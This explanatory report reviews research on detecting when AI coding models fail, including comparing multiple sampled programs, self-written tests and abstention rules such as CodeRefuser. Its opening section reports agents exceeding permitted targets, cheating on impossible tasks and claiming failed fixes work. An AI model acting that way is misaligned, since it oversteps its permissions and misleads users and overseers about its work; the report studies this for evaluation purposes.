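The forecasting experiments don't cover the newest flagship models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and three Gemini 4 models among that month's releases. There is little evidence on whether models this recent report that they can't do a coding task, and much of the evidence on their immediate predecessors comes from the developers.

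OpenAI reports a test of whether an agent facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is an important improvement if it holds up in ordinary use, but the test doesn't measure honest reporting, since an agent can stay within its permissions and still claim that a failed fix works. OpenAI also cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

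Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the company has extended its alignment tests to impossible tasks, "though it still has limits". The company's older results, summarised in *Reward Hacking*, measure cheating rather than admissions of failure. They cover the impossible coding problems and impossible tasks that involve using a computer's graphical interface. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 13.3% of the interface tasks, or 3.8% when the prompt discouraged cheating. With the same kind of prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

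An independent experiment, *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring whether an agent admits that it is stuck. It used Terminal-Bench tasks altered to be impossible, for example by asking for eleven lost records when only five had ever existed. An agent running GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks. It also avoided inventing a result, formally abandoned the task and gave the correct reason in only 26 of those 54. Some of the other 28 reports may still have been honest, because an agent got no credit if it explained the obstacle but did not formally abandon the task.

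The researchers then searched automatically for better prompts and control software, leaving the model itself unchanged. When the search rewarded only correctly abandoning tasks, the success rate on the impossible tasks used for the search rose from 45% to 94%. In a customer-service setting, the same approach produced an agent that handled 25% of new impossible tasks correctly, no better than before, and completed 28% of new solvable ones, down from 59%. A separate search that also rewarded completing solvable tasks produced an agent that completed 59% of them and never wrongly gave up. It handled 31% of the impossible tasks correctly, but that is only two more out of 32, from a single run of each.

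## Comparing several programs written for the same request

A user who can't rely on a model's confidence or its closing message can request the same program several times and check whether the programs behave the same way. If ten programs for one request return different outputs for the same input, some of them are probably wrong. This check doesn't require tests, a reference solution or access to the model's token probabilities.

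Researchers have already used disagreement between samples to find made-up facts in ordinary text, which requires judging whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Programs are easier to compare because a computer can run them on the same inputs. The agreement scores that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested compared programs without running them, which may be one reason the scores predicted failure so poorly.

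### Disagreement sets a minimum error rate

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define *incoherence* as the probability that two programs, sampled independently for the same request, return different outputs for a random input. The *error* is the probability that one sampled program returns a wrong output for a random input. They prove that, for any request and any way of choosing inputs,

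incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

The error is at least half the incoherence. The proof assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, so if two programs return different outputs, at least one is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong, which is twice the error because both programs come from the same model and prompt.

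The same argument works for whole programs, if "different" means that two programs disagree on at least one input and "wrong" means that a program fails on at least one. Suppose that, for the earlier task of adding up the even numbers between two positions in a list, inclusive, six of ten programs include the last position and four leave it out. Two programs drawn at random with replacement disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so at least half that share, 24%, are wrong. The actual share is 40%. If all ten programs left out the last position, they would never disagree and the bound would be zero, although every program would be wrong.

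Counting gives a better bound here. Only one group can be correct, and the largest has six programs, so at least four of the ten are wrong. As a fraction of the programs, this bound is never smaller than half the incoherence.

The experiments use the first definition, which also depends on how often the programs disagree. The two groups of programs return the same sum whenever the last position holds an odd number, which happens in about half of random lists. Incoherence is then about 0.24, the minimum error is 0.12, and the true error is 0.20.

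Valentin and colleagues write that the method "never produces false positives", but this assumes a single correct output. A request for any shortest route through a maze may have several correct answers, and the C function from Trail of Bits had no defined result at overflow. In such cases, two programs can disagree without either being wrong. The disagreement may still be useful because it can reveal a detail the request left open. Even a justified alarm applies to the request, not to a particular program. If nine of the ten programs are correct, the one the user received is probably fine.

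### Sixteen models on two benchmarks

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, on HumanEval and 426 tasks from MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers created 1,000 inputs per task by *fuzzing*, which here means randomly changing the benchmark's test inputs. For each input, they compared the outputs of two programs drawn at random from the ten. They measured the true error using the benchmarks' reference solutions.

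| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 30% | 11% |
| Incoherence | 12% | 6% |
| Minimum error implied by incoherence | 6% | 3% |
| Share of erroneous tasks with a disagreement | 69% | 66% |
| Error on tasks with no disagreement | 19% | 5% |

A task counts as erroneous if the researchers found at least one wrong output for it. The detection rate of about two-thirds is a share of tasks, although the abstract describes it as a share of "incorrect programs".

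The guaranteed minimum is far below the true error, so incoherence is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of the error. Agreement between programs is only mildly reassuring, since the average error on MBPP was still 19% when the programs never disagreed.

Incoherence was much better at ranking models. Ranking the 16 models by the number of tasks with a disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by the number with an error, with rank correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. Researchers could therefore compare models on new tasks without writing reference solutions. But the models ranged from small ones with 8 billion parameters to flagships, and models of similar quality would be harder to rank. A model that wrote the same wrong program every time would rank first, because its programs would never disagree. Lowering a model's temperature also makes its programs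 more alike, so a fair comparison would have to control for temperature.

### Mistakes that every program shares

If one program returns a wrong output and another returns the right one, the two disagree. So for each task in the missed third, either the programs must all have made the same mistakes or the comparison must have failed to detect a disagreement.

The 19% average error on MBPP tasks where the comparisons found no disagreement must come mostly from mistakes that the ten programs share. Missed disagreements can't explain much of it. If one program in ten fails on one input in 1,000, a thousand random comparisons would catch the fault only about 16% of the time, but a fault that rare adds almost nothing to the average error. Valentin and colleagues don't break down the missed tasks by cause.

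Some of the shared mistakes may come from flaws in the benchmark. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions may be ambiguous and reference solutions incorrect. This could help explain why even Claude 4 Opus had an average error of 27% on MBPP, compared with 6% on HumanEval.

The size of the blind spot varies greatly between models. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, lists the results for each model.

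| | Error on HumanEval | Erroneous tasks detected, HumanEval | Erroneous tasks detected, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 70% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 7% | 75% | 65% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | 28% | 40% |

The two Claude models made few errors on HumanEval, but the ten programs each model wrote for a task usually had the same ones. Claude 4 Sonnet's average error was about 6% over all HumanEval tasks and 5.3% on those where its programs agreed, so agreement was almost no evidence that a program was correct. High accuracy alone doesn't cause this, since DeepSeek-Coder R1 was nearly as accurate and its programs disagreed on three-quarters of the tasks where it made errors.

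Using several different models may not solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives shared mistakes as the reason that choosing the most common behaviour among the samples is ineffective. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, who use the term "popularity trap" for cases where several models converge on a plausible but wrong program and the vote throws out the few correct ones.

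*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that different faults can produce the same behaviour, and recommends inspecting the code by hand to find out whether failures share a cause. A user comparing programs that all give the same wrong output will see no disagreement, whether or not the faults are the same.

### Measuring how far apart the programs are

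Two programs that differ on one input in ten are much more alike than two that differ on all ten. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, argue that existing methods mostly ignore this. Their method runs ten programs on ten inputs and groups the programs whose outputs are identical throughout. The distance between two groups is their average difference over the ten inputs. On each input, the difference is

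- 0 if both return the same output,
- 1 if they return different outputs or only one crashes,
- 0.8 if both crash with different errors, and
- 0.6 if both crash with the same error.

The first score, SDE, multiplies the shares of each pair of groups by the distance between the two groups and adds up the results. The second, DSDE, compares only the group containing the first program, the one the user would see, with each of the other groups.

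In the list example, the two groups hold 60% and 40% of the programs and are about 0.5 apart. SDE is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 whichever program the user sees. DSDE is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 if that program comes from the larger group and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 if it comes from the smaller one. DSDE can therefore rate one program as riskier than another for the same request, which SDE and incoherence can't do.

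He and colleagues tested four models on LiveCodeBench, with success rates ranging from 31% for GPT-3.5 to 83% for Claude Opus 4.5. DSDE predicted whether the first program would pass with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, and SDE was only slightly worse. They report an AUC of 0.53 to 0.69 for incoherence.

That gap is hard to explain by distance. The SDE of 0.12 in the example equals the minimum error calculated from incoherence because, when no program crashes, SDE is always exactly half the incoherence of the same programs on the same inputs. Two scores in a fixed ratio rank programs identically, so they have the same AUC. Yet for GPT-4o-mini, the reported AUC is 0.83 for SDE and 0.53 for incoherence.

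The difference must come from something else, such as the treatment of crashes, the choice of inputs or how He and colleagues implemented incoherence. They classify incoherence as a yes-or-no measure, although its formula already averages over inputs. Their results for HonestCoder, another comparison method, are identical for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini to three decimal places on all three measures, which may be a copying error. Semantic distance has promising AUCs, but its advantage over incoherence needs an independent check.

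The scores were lower on other benchmarks. For GPT-4o-mini, DSDE had an AUC of 0.75 on MBPP and 0.67 on BigCodeBench. Many BigCodeBench tasks allow several correct outputs, so grouping programs by identical outputs would have put correct programs in different groups. The researchers instead grouped them by which of the request's conditions they met.

A real user may also have no test inputs to alter. When He and colleagues generated inputs without using the benchmark's tests, the AUC on LiveCodeBench fell from 0.84 to 0.79. They also acknowledge that incorrect programs may agree on every input tried, so measuring distance can still miss their errors.

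### Comparing a program with the model's own tests

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) claims that measures designed for code predict failure better than measures borrowed from ordinary text. It combines three signals. The first is the entropy of the program's five most uncertain tokens. The second is how much the wording overlaps across ten plans that the model writes in plain English. The third is the share of ten tests, also written by the model, that the program passes.

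The combination had an average AUC of 0.776 across four benchmarks and five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 0.696 for the best borrowed measure. The tests may account for most of this improvement. In a check with one model on MBPP, removing them lowered the AUC from 0.748 to 0.617, while removing either of the other signals lowered it by less than 0.01. On Qwen3-14B, the combination averaged 0.800 and the tests alone, the best single signal, averaged 0.763. The difference is 3.7 points, although the text gives it as 7.2.

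This method has a similar weakness, although it doesn't compare the behaviour of several programs. A model that misreads a request can write tests that expect the wrong result. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* shows a related case from LiveCodeBench, in which a model wrote a program and, separately, a formal condition that correct outputs should meet. Both contained the same error, so the program met the condition despite being wrong.

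### Fifty attempts at every task

Sampling many programs for each reference task can also show how a model's success rate varies by task. Rathnasuriya and Yang gave their four small models 50 attempts at each of the 378 tasks in MBPP+. The table compares the number of tasks each model never solved with the number it failed in the earlier single-attempt experiment.

| | Failed in a single attempt | Never solved in 50 attempts |
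|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 204 | about 90 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 128 | about 57 |
| OpenCoder | 109 | 45–50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 129 | 45–50 |

The number of unsolved tasks fell quickly over the first few attempts and then levelled off. Rathnasuriya and Yang report that most tasks were either solved reliably or never solved.

The middle group, tasks that a model solves only sometimes, is still large. If a model solved every task either always or never, the two columns would match. With more attempts, CodeLlama solved at least 114 tasks that it had failed in a single attempt, or 30% of the benchmark. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task would fail all 50 attempts about one time in 13, so "never" is only approximate. Some of the tasks that no attempt solved may have faulty tests or vague descriptions.

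The split suggests that a researcher mapping a model's range on a fixed budget should usually try many different tasks once or twice before trying a few tasks 50 times. Repeated attempts matter most for tasks with mixed results. Even 50 successes in 50 attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above about 94%.

Comparing programs can expose a problem when a task has mixed results, because the working and failing programs disagree on some inputs. When a model never solves a task, comparison helps only if the wrong programs behave differently from one another. Counting the distinct behaviours among the 50 failing programs for each unsolved task would directly measure how often comparison misses these failures, but Rathnasuriya and Yang report only whether each program passed.

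### What the extra programs cost

The first few extra programs provide most of the benefit. The table shows the cost of using GPT-4o on MBPP, calculated from the totals that Valentin and colleagues report for 426 tasks.

| Programs per task | Cost per task | Erroneous tasks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 cents | 40% |
| 5 | 1.0 cents | 64% |
| 10 | 2.1 cents | 72% |
| 25 | 5.2 cents | 77% |
| 50 | 10.3 cents | 81% |

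Part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks count as erroneous. With more programs, a task that the model fails only occasionally is more likely to yield at least one wrong program, and disagreement among the programs exposes such occasional errors. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that extra samples reveal mistakes the programs share.

Guaranteeing a low rate of disagreement requires more programs. By the formula in the same paper, 59 comparisons without a disagreement are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that incoherence is at most 5%. Each comparison needs two new programs, for a total of 118. The guarantee still doesn't cover an error that all the programs share.

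Running the programs can take longer than writing them. He and colleagues measured about 27 seconds per LiveCodeBench task for incoherence and 5.7 seconds for their own method, with about 3 seconds of each spent generating the programs. Most of the difference came from the number of inputs, which was 1,000 for incoherence and 10 for their method. With three programs and three inputs, their method took about 2 seconds and had an AUC of 0.78. In separate timings with another model, *Code Is More Than Text* reports 3.1 seconds for self-written tests and 7.1 seconds for comparing the text of sampled programs.

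All these figures are for short programs that are easy to run. A coding agent's change to a large project may need a database or a network connection to run. Ten attempts also cost about ten times as much as one.

When the programs do disagree, though, the user also gets an input that shows why. In the list example, a tool could show a list for which some programs return 42 and others return 30, and ask which sum is right. The user could answer without reading any code.

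## Fitting a rule for abstaining to reference tasks

A user who learns that six of ten programs agree still has to decide whether six is enough. A developer can settle this by recording how often the model succeeded on reference tasks with that much agreement. With enough recorded results, the developer can also try to predict success before the model writes any code.

### Predicting success from a hundred results

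The usual predictor is a small classifier trained on one model's past results. It converts each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning, and learns which kinds of prompt the model tends to get right. Given a new prompt, it outputs a probability of success. But every new model requires its own large set of results, which is hard to keep up with when developers release models so often.

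Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, cut this cost by reusing results from older models. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the results of several older models on thousands of questions.
2. Choose about 100 of those questions as a reference set.
3. Train a single classifier on all the older models. For each question, it typically sees how similar the question is to each reference question, and which reference questions the model answered correctly.
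4. Run the new model on the reference set, and use its results there to predict its success on other questions.

The method is for language models in general, and neither of its two test collections includes programming tasks. The larger one has 37,529 questions on subjects such as logic, arithmetic, and cause and effect. When the new questions came from the same mix as the training questions, the shared classifier did almost as well as one trained on thousands of the new model's own results. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as using more sophisticated selection methods. The "100" in the paper's title counts only the questions given to the new model. In one experiment, training the classifier also required the results of eight older models on 21,016 questions.

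The researchers then held out whole subjects, for instance training on everything except arithmetic and testing on arithmetic. Predictions generally got worse, and for some subjects they had little value. Even classifiers trained on the new model's own results did poorly on held-out subjects, so the small reference set wasn't the main problem. Embeddings may not capture what makes a question hard for a model, or the models' failures may follow no pattern that carries over between subjects.

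A larger experiment found weak predictions even on the kind of questions the predictors were trained on. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris et al., 2025) paired 41 models with 12 predictors each and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Most of the 492 pairs were close to chance, and only a few had an AUC near 0.7. It also measured how many questions a predictor could accept while keeping errors below a limit. The best model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so keeping errors below 20% required only a slight improvement. The share of accepted questions dropped sharply at a 10% limit and was close to zero at limits stricter than 5%. The predictors accepted even fewer questions on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of puzzles they hadn't been trained on.

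These results may not carry over to code, since a predictor based on fixed properties of each task did much better on SWE-bench Verified.

### Average scores and unfamiliar inputs

Predicting an average is easier than predicting individual results. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's average score on a new set of coding tasks without running any code for those tasks. It compares the new prompts with those of an older benchmark, then gives more weight to old results on prompts that resemble the new ones.

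Suppose a model solves 80% of the string-handling tasks in an old benchmark and 40% of the graph tasks. If a new benchmark is one-fifth string tasks and four-fifths graph tasks, the model's estimated score is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%. The real method learns its weights from embeddings instead of named categories. Across four CodeLlama models and nine benchmarks, Shi and colleagues report an average error of 2.15% for pass@1.

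An estimate like this could help a company choose a model, but it doesn't show which requests will fail. It also assumes that the old benchmark contains every kind of prompt in the new one, because no choice of weights could represent a kind that is missing.

Detectors of unfamiliar code compare an input with the training code, or with a sample that stands in for it, and flag the input if the two are too different. This difference partly predicts failure, since the SimSCOOD models did worse on kinds of program missing from their fine-tuning data. But models can also fail on familiar tasks and succeed on unfamiliar ones. A detector would probably accept the well-known tasks of the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, which gpt-5.4-mini mostly failed, and reject requests in Whitespace, which most of the coding agents handled well.

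A novelty detector is better suited to warning that old results may not apply than to predicting failure. *PredictaBoard* cites a 2024 method by Drapal and colleagues that combines a test for novelty with a prediction of failure.

### How CodeRefuser decides

*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also fits a rule to recorded results, but its rule uses programs the model has written for the new request. The paper's tool, CodeRefuser, determines whether the model should attempt the request.

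Zhou and colleagues define which tasks a model should decline using *H@k*, the probability that k sampled programs all fail, which equals 1 − pass@k. If 2 of 10 programs pass trusted tests, H@3 = C(8, 3) / C(10, 3) = 56 / 120, or about 0.47. By default, the model should decline a task if H@3 is above 0.2, so it should decline this one.

That standard is fairly lenient, because a model can fail a task more than half the time and still count as competent to attempt it. If each program has a probability p of working, H@3 is about (1 − p)³, which is below 0.2 whenever p is above roughly 42%.

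A new request comes without trusted tests, so CodeRefuser can't calculate H@3 directly. Instead, it follows these steps:

1. The model writes 64 programs and 64 tests.
2. CodeRefuser runs the programs on the tests and discards tests that look invalid.
3. It groups programs that return identical outputs on all the remaining tests.
4. It declines the request if no group contains a large enough share of the programs.

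A second version replaces the last step with a limit on entropy, which is higher when the programs are spread over many groups. The paper's shortcut for calculating entropy looks doubtful because it averages −log(share) over the groups, so a single stray program counts as much as a large group. If 63 of 64 programs agreed, the shortcut would give 2.09, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two groups, although the split is far more uncertain. The version based on group size avoids this problem.

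The filter in step 2 is meant to remove tests that no sensible user would run. Suppose the request is for the nth Fibonacci number, and the model writes a test with a negative n. One correct program might raise an error, another might return 0, and a third might call itself until Python stops it. These programs agree on every valid input, but the test would put them in three different groups. CodeRefuser therefore removes tests that crash too many programs, then removes some of the remaining tests with the most varied outputs.

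Varied outputs can also mean that the model doesn't understand the task, so this filter might remove the disagreement that the tool is meant to detect. Zhou and colleagues limit this risk by capping the share of tests that the second part of the filter can remove.

The developer sets the cut-offs using reference tasks with trusted tests. For each combination of cut-offs, CodeRefuser calculates the average H@3 over all the reference tasks, counting a declined task as 0. It keeps the combination only if a statistical test shows, with enough confidence, that the true average is at most 0.2.

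Trying many combinations makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the test has to be stricter. With 20 combinations and an allowed 10% chance of error overall, the standard Bonferroni correction allows each combination only 0.5%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound on how far an average can stray by chance, the observed average over 98 reference tasks (60% of HumanEval) would then have to be about 0.04 or lower to establish that the true average is at most 0.2. With 600 tasks, 0.13 would be enough. CodeRefuser may use a tighter inequality, but any such method has to be more cautious when it has fewer reference tasks.

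### How often the refusals were right

Zhou and colleagues tested CodeRefuser on HumanEval and MBPP with four open models of 7 to 33 billion parameters. They used 60% of each dataset to set the cut-offs and the rest for evaluation. To find out which tasks each model should decline, they generated 256 programs per task and ran the benchmark's tests on them.

CodeRefuser was compared with five other methods. Two relied on tests the model wrote, one of them by calculating H@3 directly. Of the other three, one used perplexity, one used the model's own judgement of whether its answers were consistent, and one was designed for ordinary text.

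The main measure was *precision*, the share of declined tasks that the model should have declined. The table shows precision on HumanEval for the version based on group size.

| | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeLlama | WizardCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining every task (at most) | 36% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Best competing method | 49% | 24% | 78% | 41% |
| CodeRefuser without the test filter | 61% | 44% | 89% | 48% |
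| CodeRefuser | 72% | 73% | 92% | 61% |
| CodeRefuser with cut-offs from MBPP | 67% | 41% | 92% | 72% |

The first row is derived from the scores of competing methods that caught every task the model should have declined. It is a useful baseline because several of those methods did little better than declining everything. CodeRefuser did clearly better, and filtering the tests improved its precision for all four models.

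Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 26.5 percentage points over the best competing method. That figure matches the HumanEval results in the table, but the same calculation for MBPP gives 18.4 points. Qwen2.5-Coder's gain of 49 points accounts for almost half of the total on HumanEval, and without it the average gain would be 19 points. Qwen2.5-Coder should have declined only about 12 of the roughly 66 HumanEval test tasks, and its scores imply that CodeRefuser declined about seven per run. A different decision on one or two tasks would therefore noticeably change CodeRefuser's precision.

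Precision doesn't measure how many failures CodeRefuser misses. The researchers chose not to report *recall*, the share of tasks needing refusal that the tool declined, because a tool can get perfect recall by declining everything. But a tool can also get high precision by declining only the most obvious cases. They do report F1, which combines precision and recall, so readers can calculate recall. On HumanEval, it was about 68% for DeepSeek-Coder, 43% for Qwen2.5-Coder, 92% for CodeLlama and 72% for WizardCoder. With Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeRefuser therefore accepted more than half of the tasks it should have declined.

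### A guarantee about the average task

CodeRefuser also comes with a mathematical guarantee. If α is the tolerance and δ is the allowed chance that the calibration goes wrong, then

P(average risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The risk of a task is its H@k if the tool accepts it and 0 if the tool declines it. The average covers all tasks of the kind the reference tasks came from, including declined tasks. The probability is over the random choice of reference tasks, so with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of the reference sets a developer might draw will produce a rule whose average risk is at most 0.2.

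Counting declined tasks as zero makes this much weaker than it sounds. Suppose a rule declines 80 of 100 requests, and the model always fails on the other 20. The average risk is

(80 × 0 + 20 × 1) / 100 = 0.2,

which meets the tolerance, although every program the user receives is wrong.

In the experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP, the rule based on perplexity had to decline more than 80% of the tasks to meet the tolerance of 0.2. A rule that declines so many will meet that tolerance whichever tasks it accepts. CodeRefuser met it by declining only about 30%. This experimental result, not the guarantee, is evidence that it chose the right tasks. A strong model can also meet the tolerance without declining any tasks if its average H@3 is below 0.2.

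The paper also states a stronger guarantee, that for each new task the tool has at least a 90% chance of either declining it or accepting it with an H@k within the tolerance. The theorem doesn't prove this, and the example above contradicts it, because 20% of the tasks have a risk of 1. On HumanEval, more than 90% of tasks stayed within the tolerance for the two models that Zhou and colleagues examined. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset.

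### Requests unlike the reference tasks

Both forms of the guarantee assume that new requests come from the same source as the reference tasks. Unfamiliar requests break that assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover the cases where users most need a warning. The tool may still work in these cases, because a model given an unfamiliar request may write programs that behave differently from one another.

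To test this, the researchers set the cut-offs on MBPP, applied them to HumanEval, and reported "no significant decline in performance". The last row of the table mostly supports this. Average precision fell from about 75% to 68%, and all four models still did better than the best competing method that had been calibrated on HumanEval itself. However, Qwen2.5-Coder's precision dropped from 73% to 41%, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim, though the drop may be partly chance because so few tasks are involved.

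The test is also undemanding, because both datasets consist of short Python exercises. The calibration curves of Spiess and colleagues also transferred between these two datasets, but not from single lines to whole functions. A more demanding test would be to set CodeRefuser's cut-offs on HumanEval and apply them to BigCodeBench or a less common language.

Impossible requests could cause a different problem. If the model writes 64 programs that all import the invented package dotenv-vault-lite, every program will crash on every test. The filter removes tests that crash too many programs, so it could remove every test. With no tests left to distinguish them, the programs would form a single group containing 100% of the samples, and the published procedure would accept the request. A real implementation may check for this, and the fix is simple, but the description of the algorithm doesn't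 include such a check. HumanEval and MBPP wouldn't reveal the problem, because their tasks are meant to be solvable.

Like other methods that compare programs, CodeRefuser assumes one correct output per input and misses mistakes that the programs share. It also requires a lot of computation, since running 64 programs on 64 tests can take up to 4,096 executions per request.

### Limiting errors among accepted programs

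A user who sees only the accepted programs needs to know what share of them are wrong. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) bounds this share. A rule that declines 80 of 100 requests and accepts wrong programs for the other 20 has an error rate of 100% by this measure, so it could not meet any useful tolerance.

The method accepts a program if its average token log-probability is above a cut-off. To set the cut-off, a developer runs the model on reference tasks and looks for the lowest value that keeps the error rate among accepted programs within the tolerance. The method uses an upper estimate of that error rate, because the observed rate in a small sample can be low by luck.

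Suppose the tolerance is 30%, and 20 of 100 accepted reference programs fail. The true error rate could be as high as about 26% at 90% confidence. The method adds 5 points because its tests may wrongly pass some faulty programs, for a total of 31%. The cut-off is too low, and the developer has to try a higher one. (The actual calculation is slightly stricter because it also corrects for trying several cut-offs.)

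With at least 90% probability over the choice of reference tasks, the error rate among accepted programs is no higher than the bound the method returns. That bound can exceed the developer's target. If no cut-off meets the target, the method returns the lowest bound it can find, as it did for CodeLlama-13B.

"Correct" has an unusually loose meaning in these experiments. Jeong and colleagues created at least 600 tests per task by running the reference solution on automatically generated inputs. By default, they count a program as correct if it would pass at least 65% of such tests, so a function that returns the wrong answer for one input in three still qualifies. The table shows GPT-4o's results under that definition. APPS and Mercury are two other collections of Python problems.

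| | APPS | MBPP | HumanEval | Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors with every program accepted | 43% | 29% | 21% | 17% |
| Errors among accepted programs | 22% | 30% | 5% | 17% |
| Programs accepted | 34% | 99.6% | 16% | 99.8% |

The rule was most useful on APPS, where it halved the error rate by declining two-thirds of the tasks. On MBPP and Mercury, GPT-4o already met the tolerance, so the rule accepted almost everything and the user gained nothing. GPT-4o also met the tolerance on HumanEval without the rule, but the rule declined most of the tasks, probably because HumanEval has only 164 problems, which leaves too few reference tasks to establish that a 21% error rate is really below 30%.

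The APPS result is surprising because average token probability barely separated working from failing code in the small models that Rathnasuriya and Yang studied. GPT-4o is a stronger model, and APPS problems may vary more in difficulty, which makes ranking easier. The loose definition of correctness could also make ranking easier if it removes borderline failures.

Generating hundreds of tests seems to matter less than Jeong and colleagues suggest. They write that a version using only 21 of the tests supplied with APPS accepts fewer programs than the full method. But in their results table, that version accepted 33.9% with an error rate of 22.6%, compared with 33.7% and 22.4% for the full method.

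Another experiment added test results to the score. For GPT-3.5 on MBPP, the error rate fell from 49% to 15%, with 58% of programs accepted. But half of the score was the share of held-out tests that the program passed, and those tests appear to come from running the reference solution, which a user with a new request does not have.

The guarantee holds for any score, so a developer could replace token probability with CodeRefuser's measure of agreement and keep the bound on accepted programs. The result would pair a more informative score with a more useful guarantee. New requests would still have to resemble the reference tasks, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits where the method applies.

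### Handing declined requests to other tools

A declined request still needs an answer. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) proposes a system that converts the model's uncertainty into a calibrated chance of success. The system accepts the program if that chance is above a threshold and otherwise passes the request to other tools.

The choice of tool would depend on why the model is uncertain. If the request lacks information, the system could prompt the model for a plan that clarifies the intent, or generate several programs and rank them. If the model lacks knowledge of a library, the system could supply documentation and run a compiler on the result. If the task is too hard, the system could split it into smaller steps. The system would abstain only if the model remained uncertain afterwards.

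The proposal is short, and its early results cover only calibration and abstention, not the tools. On MBPP+, a version of Platt scaling that gives extra weight to failing programs had a Brier score of 0.162 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.172 for CodeLlama, compared with 0.216 and 0.215 for isotonic regression. Isotonic regression finds the rising curve with the lowest squared error on the data used to fit it, so the weighted version shouldn't score so much better unless the two methods started from different confidence scores or used different test data.

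Rathnasuriya and Yang also report an accuracy of over 70% when the system accepts 80% of the programs. This can't be true of CodeLlama if it passes 46% of MBPP+, as it did in their other study. Even if the system accepted every working program, only 46 of every 80 accepted programs, or 57.5%, would work. The pass rate seems to be the same in both studies, because CodeLlama's Brier score after ordinary Platt scaling is 0.248, which is what always predicting a 46% chance of passing would give.

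The claim is possible for DeepSeek-Coder, which passes about 66% of the tasks. Given 100 requests and an accuracy of 70% on the programs it accepts, the system would accept 56 working programs and 24 failing ones. It would defer the other 20, about half of which would have worked, so the tools would spend about half their effort on programs that needed no repair. They would never receive the 24 failing programs that the system had accepted.
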